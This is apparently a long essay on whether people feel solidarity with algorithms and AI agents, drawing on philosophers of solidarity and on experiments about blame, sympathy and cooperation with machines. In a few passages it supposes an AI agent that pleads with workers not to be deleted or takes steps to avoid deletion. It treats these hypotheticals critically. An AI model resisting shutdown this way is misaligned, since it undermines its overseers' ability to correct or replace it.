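In a reply printed in Sangiovanni's book, the philosopher Avery Kolers denies that solidarity has to be mutual or joint. His example comes from the Trinidadian writer C. L. R. James, who as a young man had to choose a cricket club. Maple was for the brown-skinned middle class and did not want dark members, while Shannon was for the black lower middle class. James was dark, but he had the right connections and joined Maple. Another player, Wilton St. Hill, was light enough for Maple but turned it down, saying "they wouldn't want my brothers." St. Hill acted alone and without a shared plan, but Kolers counts his refusal as solidarity because he openly threw in his lot with others, at some cost to his prospects, when he could have done otherwise.

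Kolers also distrusts identification as a starting point for solidarity, because people identify most easily with those who resemble them. When someone of lower rank challenges a surgeon's status, for example, the surgeon sides with other surgeons. Kolers thinks a person can take up another's cause without first finding a likeness, so the packer need not see any likeness between herself and the software.

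But she does have to find the right party to stand with. Donahue (2018), reviewing Kolers's earlier book *A Moral Theory of Solidarity*, describes the duty Kolers defends. We must side with whoever is treated most inequitably in a conflict, act as they direct or would direct, and accept the same treatment they receive. We may argue with them in private, but once they settle on a plan, we must follow it unless it would directly harm people who are even worse off.

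In the warehouse that party is Pruitt. If she wants the agent scrapped, the packer's fund puts the packer on the wrong side. Under the same rule, if Pruitt also wants Lund fired, a packer who thinks he is a scapegoat may tell Pruitt so but may not campaign for him, unless losing his job would leave him worse off than Pruitt. Donahue asks why we can't accept the victims' account of an injustice without also accepting their remedy. The packer could then believe Pruitt's whole account of the dismissal and still defend Lund.

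For the agent itself to be the party we defer to, it would need its own judgments about how others treat it. A current agent will write a moving request not to be deleted if the software company has trained it to, and anyone who obeyed that request might only be doing what the company wanted. People can coach a human victim too, but coaching distorts a view the victim already has. If a future system did have interests and a will, Kolers's duty could become very demanding, because others could copy, edit and delete the system whenever they liked, and it might well be treated worse than anyone else involved.

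Software could also take Pruitt's side. Kolers describes a person in solidarity as a kind of understudy, and an AI agent handling Pruitt's appeal could be an excellent one, since it would follow her directions without tiring or pushing its own plan. But Kolers also requires accepting the same treatment as she receives, which the agent could not do because it has no wages to lose. A lawyer who is paid regardless of the result falls short in a similar way.

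### Carrying costs for someone similar

The most permissive account comes from bioethics. Prainsack and Buyx (2016), in *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, define solidarity as an enacted commitment to carry the costs of assisting others in whom a person recognises a relevant similarity. The costs range from giving up a seat on a bus to donating an organ. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Solidarity* (2011), which has an early version of the definition, gives the example of two air travellers who will both miss a connecting flight because their plane leaves late. On this account solidarity is a practice, so a packer who felt sorry for the agent but did nothing would not be showing it.

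Solidarity depends on the similarity the helper notices. Prainsack and Buyx describe a student who helps a colleague prepare for an exam because she remembers being frightened of exams herself. If she had noticed only that the colleague belonged to a social elite she despised, she would not have helped. What people notice depends partly on how politicians and others talk. *Solidarity in Health Research Regulation* (2021) traces this to learned categories, such as nationality, that people use to sort themselves and others. Public support for welfare payments weakens when people stop seeing recipients as part of "us".

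So the packer may well pass this part of the test. She might say that the firm blamed the agent for somebody else's bad data, and that it does the same to her every month. She has to recognize the similarity herself, which would be easier if the firm had introduced its software as a new colleague.

It is unclear whether the packer's money would count as "assisting" the agent. According to Prainsack and Buyx, solidarity supports whoever is vulnerable at that moment. The money would pay for servers and a licence, but that would help the agent only if running were good for it. If it isn't, their definition can be read in two ways. If an attempt to assist is enough, the packer shows solidarity by mistake, like somebody who gives to an appeal for a person who turns out not to exist. If solidarity needs a real recipient, she doesn't show it. Lund is a suitable recipient on either reading, because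 the money would help him pay his rent.

Prainsack and Buyx do not require reciprocity for a single act of solidarity, though they rule out acts done mainly from self-interest. Reciprocity becomes important when solidarity is built into institutions such as public health insurance, where people give more readily if they know that others will support them in turn. Software could give a great deal to such a scheme, but it would never fall ill and cannot be in need. This would change if a machine came to have a welfare of its own, and nothing in Prainsack and Buyx's definition excludes that.

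### Widening "us"

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that people create solidarity by coming to see strangers as "one of us", rather than discovering it in a shared human nature. In his view, the feeling is strongest when "us" is a smaller group than the human race. *Solidarity with the Non/Human* quotes his claim that this view is incompatible with any "natural" dividing line between you and a dog, or "you and one of Asimov's robots", the reasoning, talking machines of Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Philosophers had used such a line to mark where moral obligation stops and mere benevolence begins.

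Rorty denied that nature draws the line between "us" and "them", but this doesn't make robots part of "us". He thought the line moves as we become more sensitive to others' pain and humiliation.

Abbey's *Closer kinships* (2016) examines how far Rorty's account of solidarity could extend to animals. Rorty thought that sad stories had done more for human rights than arguments had, because they bring out small similarities such as cherishing one's parents and children. Many animals share this attachment, and Abbey points to a campaign in which the actor Edie Falco asks mothers to think of circus elephants whose calves are taken from them. Rorty also wrote that pain ties us to animals without language. But he called a common susceptibility to humiliation the only social bond we need, and he thought only human beings could be humiliated. Abbey finds no detailed argument for this. She cites Lior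 Erez's interpretation, on which cruelty humiliates people by destroying the description they give of themselves.

On that interpretation, an AI agent is the opposite of a dog, which can be hurt but has no self-description to lose. The agent can produce a self-description of any length, and an engineer can replace that description in an afternoon, but there is no good evidence that this hurts the agent. Since Rorty treated humiliation as an especially cruel form of pain, having a self-description is not enough for the agent to be humiliated. He also observed that people in great pain lose the words for it, so others have to speak for them. Software can already produce the words, but we have reason to doubt that it feels pain.

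An algorithm might not always fail Rorty's test, because he set no condition in advance. For him, solidarity depends on which similarities strike people, so a good enough story about a lonely robot might lead them to include it. This openness helps people notice suffering they used to overlook, but it gives them little protection against being moved by a story about something that doesn't suffer. Rorty's critics already had a related worry about who decides. According to *Tinkering with Truth, Tinkering with Difference* (2021), Richard Bernstein suspected that Rorty's "we" sometimes meant everyone who agreed with him, and Nancy Fraser objected that he ignored deep social divisions that set one "we" against another.

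Such a division could easily run between workers and software. Abbey reports Rorty's view that people include others when they feel safe and exclude them when they feel threatened. If animals began to carry a virus that killed people, he thought, talk of justice between species would stop at once. In *Who Are We?*, Rorty describes the title question as one that a party leader might ask, hoping to turn people thrown together by accident into people united for a task. Warehouse staff who united to stop software from choosing whom to dismiss would be a "we" of this kind, with the software outside it.

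Solidarity can extend beyond humans without including machines. *Solidarity with the Non/Human* discusses Timothy Morton, who thinks solidarity should cover everything that lives together in the biosphere. The essay notes that an approach centred on living things risks leaving out Asimov's robots.

### Comfort from someone who has been there

People also want solidarity from others, and some now turn to chatbots for it. The philosopher Evan Selinger argues in *Seeking Existential Solidarity in the Age of AI* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2025) that AI cannot provide "existential solidarity," by which he means the comfort of hearing from people who can speak to struggles we care about and who live, as we do, in fragile, mortal bodies.

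Selinger's main example is *Love's Work*, a memoir that the philosopher Gillian Rose wrote while she was dying of ovarian cancer. ChatGPT gave him a line about love that could almost have been hers. Selinger thinks the line is worth less to a reader in distress because it doesn't come from someone who has loved.

Novels seem to be a counterexample, because they comfort people even though their characters do not exist. Selinger responds by citing James Baldwin, who said Dostoevsky and Dickens had shown him that his torments connected him with everyone alive. Baldwin named the authors, not their characters. Dickens had worked in a factory as a child while his parents were in a debtors' prison, and though he had not lived through everything he described, he knew what it was to be vulnerable.

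If Pruitt received two identically worded letters, one from an AI agent and one from a woman who lost her job after an illness three years ago, she would learn only from the second that a real person had lived through this. The second letter is testimony, which only someone who has had the experience can give. Even Lund could write such a letter if he had once lost a job himself.

Selinger limits the claim to "anything like what currently exists", but he also relies on philosophers who argue that real empathy needs a living body, which would make the barrier close to permanent. The example of the two letters supports only the more modest claim. Pruitt needs a writer who went through something similar and to whom it mattered. If a machine could lose something it valued, it could be a witness to that loss, with or without a mortal body.

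### Two separate absences

A lack of moral responsibility cannot fully explain why nobody stands with algorithms, as the cases of infants, animals and companies show.

| | Can be answerable for what it does? | Can be wronged for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult such as Lund | Yes | Yes |
| An infant | No | Yes |
| A dog | No, on most views | Yes, on most views |
| A company | Yes, according to List | No, on most views |
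| The points formula | No | No |
| An AI agent | Disputed | Disputed |

Nobody holds a baby responsible for anything, yet people would give up a great deal for one. Concern for another being therefore doesn't depend on its being responsible, though being a partner in solidarity may. An infant cannot make or keep a commitment, so on Sangiovanni's account its parents give it love rather than solidarity. Kolers and Rorty require less for solidarity. Abbey notes that animals can never claim rights for themselves and so depend on human advocates, much like small children.

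If List is right, companies can be moral agents and bear blame, as the ferry company that let the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sail could. Yet few people would feel solidarity with a company as such. When people in a town campaign to save a factory, they are mostly thinking of its workers. Kolers remarks that formal corporate agents do not require solidarity, meaning that rules and offices already bind their members together, whereas a movement is held together only by its members' willingness to stand together. The components of an AI agent are even more tightly integrated than the members of a company.

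An ordinary algorithm is not a fit target of blame because it lacks judgment, control or a will, and it is not a fit object of solidarity because nothing that happens to it matters to it. Engineers could build a machine that meets one of these conditions without the other. An agent that could discuss its decisions well might become answerable for them without gaining any claim to solidarity. A machine that could suffer but reasoned no better than a dog would deserve protection, though it would be pointless to blame it. Because blame and solidarity depend on different things, the finding that people blame an algorithm less than a manager does not explain why they sympathise with it less, if they do.

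### Does standing depend on what happens inside?

Everything so far assumes that an algorithm's claim on us depends on what it is like in itself. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh rejects the assumption. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual theories give a being moral consideration because of its own properties, such as consciousness.
2. We never have direct access to those properties, only to how the being appears to us in a particular relation and society.
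3. So moral consideration is something people grant within relations, on the basis of features as they experience them.
4. So we may owe some consideration to a robot that takes part in social life, even if it is not conscious.

Coeckelbergh thinks the question of robot rights makes sense only for particular relations, and that what we owe some robots might amount to "soft" rights, much weaker than human ones. He compares this with the difference between a pig in the meat industry and a pet. In the same way, a points formula in a spreadsheet would have no claim on anyone, while an agent that had talked with the night shift every day for two years might have a small one. On this view, the packer's offer can be taken seriously.

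The argument is weak where it moves from the second step to the third. A doctor also knows a patient's pain only through its signs, but she treats the pain itself, and she changes her mind if she learns that the signs were faked. Similarly, a pet pig and a farmed pig can suffer equally, and many people would conclude that the farmed pig deserves better, which means judging our relation to the pig by something outside that relation. Coeckelbergh agrees that we must examine such differences critically, but it is hard to see how to do so without asking what the animal feels. With software, a company also designs the appearance, so if a friendly voice and a first name were enough to earn consideration, the company could simply add them.

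Still, his approach has a practical advantage. People may live with machines for a long time before anyone can determine whether the machines are conscious, and a theory that requires proof of consciousness gives little guidance in the meantime.

*About Machines and the Moral Community* (Neely, 2014) bases membership in the moral community on a property of the being itself, namely having interests. Philosophers once required rationality and later sentience, the capacity to feel, but Neely thinks sentience is also an inadequate criterion. She argues that an autonomous machine has interests if it can form desires about the course of its own existence, and that ignoring its claims would repeat past errors. She therefore recommends moral generosity toward such machines.

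Neely is surely right that pain is too narrow a test, since it is still wrong to rob or kill people who are born unable to feel physical pain. But those people have joys, fears and plans, so the example does not show that a being with no experience at all can have interests. Suppose the warehouse agent took steps to avoid deletion because a deleted agent cannot cut wage costs. It would be pursuing the director's goal, and it would be odd to say that the director had wronged it by switching it off. Neely could reply that people's desires also come from outside, from their genes and upbringing, and are still their own. The dispute then depends on whether a being must be able to feel the lack of something in order to desire it. If so, Neely's test excludes the same machines as the test she wants to replace. Otherwise, a sufficiently independent agent could pass without feeling anything.

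In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", and argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She grants that generosity toward robots is attractive but thinks this position overlooks its drawbacks. In the warehouse, one drawback is that a day's pay that goes to the agent's licence does not go to Pruitt.

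Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take the opposite view on rights in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, but they, too, think much depends on what people choose to build. They recommend designing AIs so that people's reactions to them match their real moral status, and not building AIs whose status is unclear. A firm that followed this advice would not give the points formula a face or a name. It would also refuse to buy an agent that begged the night shift to save it, unless there were good reason to think the agent had something to lose.

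## Where does empathy go when an algorithm decides?

The packer who offers a day's pay to keep the agent is hypothetical. Experiments usually measure something smaller, such as how sorry people feel, on a scale from 1 to 5, after somebody makes a terrible decision. If Lund draws up the dismissal list, colleagues may feel for him as well as for Pruitt, since few people enjoy choosing who will lose their job. If the algorithm draws it up, nobody is in Lund's position. The concern he would have received might go to Pruitt instead, or it might never arise.

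### A crash with no good outcome

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) compared people's feelings about a human driver and a driving system facing the same crash. In the scenario, an out-of-control red car rams a black car from behind, and the black car cannot brake in time. Either "Mr. Y", an experienced driver with a clean record, or "X", an equally skilled driving system, must choose between staying in lane and killing two pedestrians or swerving right and killing one. The 254 participants, all in China and about 25 years old on average, learned what the decision-maker did and rated how strongly they felt ten emotions.

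A second experiment, with 269 people, moved the crash to a cliff road, where the car can avoid hitting the two pedestrians only by going over the edge and killing Mr. Y. He is in the car whoever is driving. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (slight) to 5 (intense).

| What the decision-maker does | Sympathy: human | Sympathy: AI | Anger: human | Anger: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves, killing one pedestrian to save two | 4.39 | 3.97 | 2.27 | 2.78 |
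| Stays in lane, killing two pedestrians | 3.98 | 3.58 | 3.20 | 3.35 |
| Goes over the cliff, killing Mr. Y to save two pedestrians | 4.05 | 2.45 | 2.06 | 2.72 |
| Stays on the cliff road, killing two pedestrians to save Mr. Y | 3.48 | 3.70 | 3.07 | 2.49 |

The first experiment is the fairer comparison. Across both decisions, sympathy averaged 4.18 for the human driver and 3.81 for the AI, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Anger averaged 2.74 for the driver and 3.02 for the AI, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation that was barely statistically significant. People are less outraged by an algorithm than by a person when either discriminates, but here they were angrier at the AI. Nobody in the crash bears the pedestrians any ill will, so the human driver has no prejudice for people to condemn.

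The largest gap in the table, 4.05 against 2.45, comes from the cliff road, but the comparison is not a fair one because Mr. Y sacrifices his own life and the AI sacrifices someone else's. We would also feel differently about a human chauffeur who drove a passenger off a cliff than about a driver who sacrificed himself. When the car killed the pedestrians to save Mr. Y, people were less angry at the AI than at Mr. Y, probably because protecting a passenger looks less selfish than protecting oneself. Dong and colleagues suggest that people expect a car to be loyal to its owner. A version with a human chauffeur would help separate that expectation from feelings about machines.

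It is also unclear whom the participants felt sorry for. Dong and colleagues sometimes treat the ratings as sympathy with the decision-maker and sometimes as sympathy for the dead. Sympathy with the decision-maker fits the results better. In the first experiment, sympathy was higher when one pedestrian died than when two did, and in the second it was lowest when Mr. Y's own car took him over the cliff. Participants are unlikely to have pitied Mr. Y least in that case, so they more likely withheld sympathy from a decision-maker whose choice they disliked.

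Some participants disliked the AI before it had chosen anything. In the second experiment, they rated how acceptable the decision-maker was before and after they learned the outcome. Mr. Y averaged 4.00 before and 3.50 after, while the AI averaged 2.27 before and 2.65 after. The lack of sympathy may therefore come partly from an objection to a machine making the choice at all. A colleague who thinks no software should pick people for dismissal might react the same way however carefully it picked.

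### The pilot and his commanders

Mr. Y is alone in his car, but most people who make hard decisions at work have a superior. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) takes its scenario from the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military has found terrorists planning a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike on them. Then a child enters the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must either launch the missile and risk the child's life or cancel the strike and risk the bombing.

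The first of their three experiments had 720 participants. More people thought the pilot was wrong to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%), while more thought the two machines were wrong to launch (28%) than to cancel (20%). The pilot also received more blame than the machines for cancelling and somewhat less for launching.

In the two later experiments, Malle and colleagues asked participants what the decision-maker should do before telling them what it did. The answers were nearly identical for the pilot, the drone and the AI, so people probably didn't think a human had a stronger duty to launch. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw different justifications for the human's and the machines' decisions. A pilot who launches is doing what his commanders approved, and a pilot who cancels is going against them. People seemed to see the machines as outside the chain of command, so obedience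 excused them less and disobedience counted less against them.

The third experiment tested this by letting the pilot check with his commanders and receive full authority to decide. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame, on a 100-point scale, for cancelling than for launching. For the pilot with full authority, the difference was 8.5 points. Malle and colleagues also tried calling the drone "autonomous" only once instead of throughout the story, and found no reliable difference between how people blamed the drone and the pilot. The two results are consistent with each other, but neither is strong. The effect of giving the pilot authority narrowly missed significance (*p* = .07).

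The pilot's position helped him only if he obeyed, because Strawson's plea "they left him no alternative" can't excuse someone who refused. By this reasoning, colleagues who thought the layoffs necessary would excuse Lund for sending the director the list but might resent him for tearing it up.

These results also leave out everyone who rejected the premise. In the first experiment, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone explained their answers with remarks such as "it's a machine", and the researchers excluded them. Most of these people gave the machine little or no blame. In Strawson's terms they exempted it, as we would a faulty brake, rather than sympathizing with it.

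### Imagining oneself in the other's place

People who read about Mr. Y or the pilot can ask what they would have done in his place. They can imagine having a second to react, or defying a commander over the radio, and may judge him less harshly as a result. Few people have any idea what it would be like to be a driving system, so they can judge only its action.

In the trolley problem, people often blame a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people blamed robots for this in similar ways in Japan and the United States. One explanation is that we understand a person who cannot bring himself to pull the lever, because most of us doubt that we could do it either, while a robot has no horror of killing to excuse its refusal. *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic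 Moral Dilemma* (Malle, Scheutz and others, 2025), which reports 13 studies, makes this argument but describes its evidence as mixed.

In an experiment from about 2015, described in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, Scheutz and Malle told 199 people about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners aboard. A repairman or a repair robot can send it down a side rail, where hitting a lone miner will slow it enough to save the four. In an earlier version of the story, the lone miner's death was a side effect of saving the others. In that version, the human got more blame than the robot for diverting the train (an average of 60 out of 100 against 40) and less for leaving it alone (12 against 29). In the new version, blame averaged about 42 for diverting the train and 22 for leaving it alone, and it made no difference whether a human or a robot decided.

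When saving the four meant using a man as a brake, people were as forgiving of the robot that held back as of the repairman. If leniency came from imagining the repairman's horror, he should have kept his advantage. The new wording also emphasized the lives saved more, so this may not be a clean test. But the human's advantage clearly depends on how the experimenter describes the scenario.

People can also become less lenient toward a human after judging a robot. Scheutz and Malle had each participant judge one actor and then the other. When the repairman came first, 14% said it was wrong of him to leave the train alone. When participants had just read about a robot that did the same thing, 35% said he was wrong. Scheutz and Malle speculate that, next to a robot, a man who lets events take their course starts to look like a passive machine, and people expect better of him. Lund's colleagues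 might likewise be less willing to accept his excuse that he was just applying the formula once they had seen software do it.

The explanation also implies that a machine with feelings should receive more understanding, since people would have something to imagine. *Humanization or intellectualization* supports this with a study in which 347 drivers imagined sharing the road with self-driving cars that drove abnormally. The drivers reported less negative emotion and less hostile driving toward a car that could feel than toward one that could plan and act. By contrast, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) found that people judged machines more as they judge humans when the machines seemed to have more agency, but not when they seemed better able to feel. Both findings could be right, since people may be gentler with a machine that can feel yet still not judge its decisions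 as they would a person's.

A simpler possibility is that people excuse anyone they know to be under pressure, without imagining anything very vividly. The pilot's story includes his commanders and his duty to them. The AI agent at the warehouse also has orders, because the director told it to cut wage costs by a tenth. If colleagues heard more about that instruction, they might blame the agent less, but that wouldn't mean they felt sorry for it.

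### The people the decision harms

There is much less evidence on sympathy for people harmed by an algorithm than on blame for the algorithm. Some participants in Lee's study expected workers to find it demeaning to be judged by an algorithm. That is empathy, but Lee did not measure whether these participants were also more concerned about what happened to the workers.

The most direct result comes from road accidents. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites an experiment in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by humans. They also thought the victims of the automated crash deserved more compensation. This is what we would expect if people gave the injured person the concern they might otherwise have given a driver. But participants also put more blame on the automation and its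 designers, so they may have wanted a company to pay more without feeling any sorrier for the victim.

Pruitt might receive more empathy or less if software makes the decision instead of Lund. Colleagues who hear that Lund lay awake over the list may give him some of the pity they would otherwise give her, while software doesn't suffer and so gives them no reason to pity it. On the other hand, having someone to blame draws attention to the victim. Without that, a colleague might feel sorry for Pruitt for an afternoon and then stop thinking about it.

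An experimenter could separate these possibilities by telling participants the story of Pruitt's dismissal, with either Lund or the algorithm drawing up the list. The experimenter would then ask how sorry they feel for Pruitt and, separately, how sorry they feel for Lund or the algorithm, two questions that the driving study combined. Giving participants some money that they could keep or pass to Pruitt would show whether their sympathy leads them to help her.

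### Helping a colleague

The experiments described so far measure sympathy, anger, blame and ideas about who deserves what, which are at best stand-ins for solidarity with an algorithm. A person could report sympathy for a driving system and still not give up a minute of their time for it. The research on workers comes closer because participants in one experiment made a small sacrifice, though for other people.

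*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) summarises research by Armin Granulo of the Technical University of Munich and three colleagues. They first surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics, and found that those with algorithmic managers were less inclined to help colleagues, even after accounting for pay, job satisfaction, firm size and other factors. A survey cannot rule out every other difference between firms that use algorithms and firms that don't, so they also ran an experiment.

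Researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned each worker to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person, then invited all the workers to give others advice on writing slogans. Those who had worked under the algorithm offered about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the others', so it is unlikely that a lack of knowledge about the task explains the difference.

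In a further study, participants read about a workplace where a manager evaluated performance or planned the work, either alone or with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the wish to help others when it evaluated people, but not when it drew up schedules. Keeping a human in charge did not remove the effect. So if software scores a hundred employees and a manager reviews the scores, the staff may be slower to help one another even though a person makes the final decision.

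Granulo and colleagues recommend involving workers in the design of such systems, partly to make them less likely to feel objectified. Perhaps workers whom a manager treats as a set of numbers begin to see their coworkers that way too. Alternatively, people may just be less generous toward an employer that leaves the judging to software, since their advice to other workers would also have benefited the company. Advising strangers on a platform is also a modest kindness that involves no common cause, so it is better evidence about everyday helpfulness than about whether people would strike for one another.

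### Automated management and organised workers

The philosophers Darian Meacham and Francesco Tava think the threat extends to organised solidarity. Meacham and Tava, in *The Algorithmic Disruption of Workplace Solidarity*, use a narrower definition than Prainsack and Buyx. For them, solidarity aims at overcoming an injustice, and people who act in solidarity must perceive a risk to themselves and expect others to do the same for them in return. Their argument can be put as follows:

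1. Workers learn solidarity by meeting and talking regularly, and institutions such as unions make it last.
2. They will take risks for one another only if they can predict that the others would do the same.
3. They need to perceive an injustice and a decision that they could change.
4. Automated management weakens each of these conditions.
5. So solidarity at work becomes less likely to form.

The fourth step rests mostly on labour platforms, which use algorithms to hand out jobs. A platform can spread its workers across the world, so that they never meet. It can rank them, which makes coworkers rivals for the next job. Some workers build an online profile to get round clients' prejudices, and it is hard to rely on someone when you don't know who they are. If the algorithm cuts somebody's pay or closes their account, there is no supervisor's judgment for the others to challenge. Platforms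 can also nudge workers with rewards and games, so that staying out for one more hour feels like their own idea.

The supporting evidence is suggestive. Meacham and Tava cite a survey of online gig workers by Mark Graham and colleagues, in which 74% said they rarely or never spoke face to face with others who used the platforms, and 94% belonged to no union or workers' association. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this isolation is due to algorithms, since freelance translators who work at home are isolated too. Meacham and Tava call their argument largely speculative and mean it as a call to pay attention.

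Much of this applies less to the warehouse than to a platform. Pruitt's colleagues share a building and eat lunch together. They compete because only ten people will go and every low score makes the others a little safer, but they would compete just as much if Lund ranked them by hand. The algorithm measures them constantly and makes the ranking harder to dispute. Granulo and colleagues' survey suggests that the lunches matter, since regular contact among workers protected their willingness to help one another.

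Platform workers have also organised. In August 2016, Deliveroo riders in London stopped work for several days over a plan to pay them per delivery instead of per hour. Meacham and Tava themselves note that Callum Cant, who wrote *Riding for Deliveroo*, documented networks that riders built through social media, which also run on algorithms. Riders can organise more easily than online freelancers because they work in the same streets and wait outside the same restaurants. But they also had little trouble finding someone to oppose, because they could hold the company responsible for the pay scheme even if no manager had chosen what any one rider earned.

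Protests are stronger evidence that solidarity can survive algorithmic management than that it survives unharmed. News reports cover strikes, but not the ones that never happened because nobody knew whom to call. Meacham and Tava claim that solidarity becomes less likely, which a few strikes cannot refute. Testing this would require a comparison of similar workers with and without automated management, of the kind Granulo and colleagues made for everyday help.

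Machines may even bring people closer together. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reported six studies with 3,312 participants in all. People who thought about the growing number of robot workers became less prejudiced against other human groups and more willing to accept their members as leaders or relatives by marriage. In a simulated economy, they also paid people of different groups more equally. The researchers attribute this to "panhumanism", a sense that all humans belong to one group, which becomes more noticeable beside something not human.

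This seems to contradict Granulo and colleagues, but the machines had different roles in the two sets of studies. Jackson and colleagues had people think about robots as a new kind of worker, while the algorithm in the slogan experiment managed them. Working alongside a robot might remind staff of what they have in common, while being scored by an algorithm might make them more aware of who is ahead. Testing this would take an experiment with both a robot coworker and an algorithmic manager that measures what people do for one another as well as how they feel about other groups.

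## Do people treat algorithms fairly, and do they feel guilty when they do not?

When gig workers give less advice after an algorithm has managed them, their behavior is more informative than a sympathy rating, because giving advice takes time. Economists get similar evidence from games played for real money. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, and their combined choices determine how much each is paid. Cooperating means accepting a cost or a risk for a partner, so researchers can see what people will give up without asking them. These games also test reciprocity, the readiness to return what others have given, which Meacham and Tava consider part of solidarity.

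Zhou and colleagues' pooled studies found that people behave less generously toward machines than toward humans. The individual games help to explain why.

### The price of exploiting a partner

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues paid nearly 2,000 people to play one of five games once, with either an anonymous human or an AI. Each point was worth two cents. In the Trust game, the opener can either end the game immediately or cooperate, in which case the responder decides how it ends.

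| What the players do | Opener's points | Responder's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opener stops the game | 30 | 30 |
| Both cooperate | 70 | 70 |
| Opener cooperates, responder exploits | 0 | 100 |

A responder who exploits the opener earns $2.00 instead of $1.40. The opener ends up with nothing, which is worse than stopping at once.

Three of the other games change the risks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and the payoffs are like those above. Chicken is similar, but both players get nothing if neither cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays each player 100 points, while a player who defects gets 50 whatever the partner does. The table shows how many participants cooperated with each kind of partner and how many expected the partner to cooperate.

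| Game and role | Cooperated: human partner | Cooperated: AI partner | Expected cooperation: human | Expected cooperation: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, opener | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, responder | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but they cooperated less often in return. The evidence for this is by far clearest among responders in the Trust game. The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

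In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI, telling some participants that it earned money for an institution and others nothing about how it reasoned. Responders in the Trust game still exploited it. In Chicken, people cooperated more than before, partly because they exploited the AI less and partly, it seems, because they had become more cautious during the pandemic.

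The ninth experiment used a new game, Reciprocity, in which one player can be unmistakably kind to the other. After the opener cooperates, the responder can stop and take a sure payoff, or hand the decision back with no chance of earning more. The opener then either takes $2 and leaves the responder nothing, or splits the money, with $1 each. Of the openers who reached this point, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

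Karpus and colleagues conclude that people feel guilty about exploiting humans but not AI. The title of an earlier paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, makes a similar claim. This slightly overstates the contrast. Among Americans who exploited a partner in the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt averaged 1.5 toward humans and 0.7 toward AI on a scale from 0 to 6. Even the guilt toward humans was mild, although people who expected to feel very guilty had probably cooperated and so were not included in the average.

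### Why distrust does not explain it

Distrust probably does not explain why responders in the Trust game cooperated less with the AI than with a human. People who distrust a partner defect to protect themselves, but a responder needs no protection because the opener has already cooperated and can do nothing more. Openers do need to trust the responder, and they cooperated with the AI as readily as with a human.

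A desire to beat the machine would not explain the results. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead but earns 50 points instead of the 100 they would have earned by cooperating. Few participants gave up points to finish ahead, and they did not reliably do so more often against the AI. Treating the AI as a member of a rival group would not explain the results either. People usually cooperate less with rival groups because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants expected as much cooperation from the AI as from humans.

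The instructions may partly explain the equal expectations, since the first participants read that the AI was "being developed" to respond to outcomes much as people do. But this would not affect the argument about responders, who knew what their partner had done.

Distrust does appear in other settings. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real participants. Across treatments, 74% of players in a version of the Trust game trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. The players also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people. So distrust can reduce cooperation with machines, but people who don't distrust a machine may still exploit it.

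### Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play two of the games, with translated instructions and similar pay, and compared them with the earlier American participants.

| | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
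| Responders who cooperated, Trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Players who cooperated, Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese participants who exploited the AI reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same. The Japanese participants felt similarly about exploiting a human and an AI.

The evidence from Karpus and colleagues better supports the claim that exploitation of algorithms is weaker in Japan than their conclusion that it is absent there. Japanese responders cooperated ten percentage points less often with the AI than with a human, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed across the two games. The difference between the countries is clear in the Trust game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it could be due to chance.

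The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Komatsu and colleagues found that Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, so Japanese participants may have thought they were hurting the AI. They may also have cared more about their reputation, or imagined a person who would lose money. Karpus and colleagues offer all of these explanations as speculation. They also cannot tell whether guilt made people cooperate, since they measured it after the game. Still, the results show that people do not treat machines this way to the same extent everywhere. Both groups met the same software, so the software itself cannot explain the difference.

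### A mistake in the customer's favour

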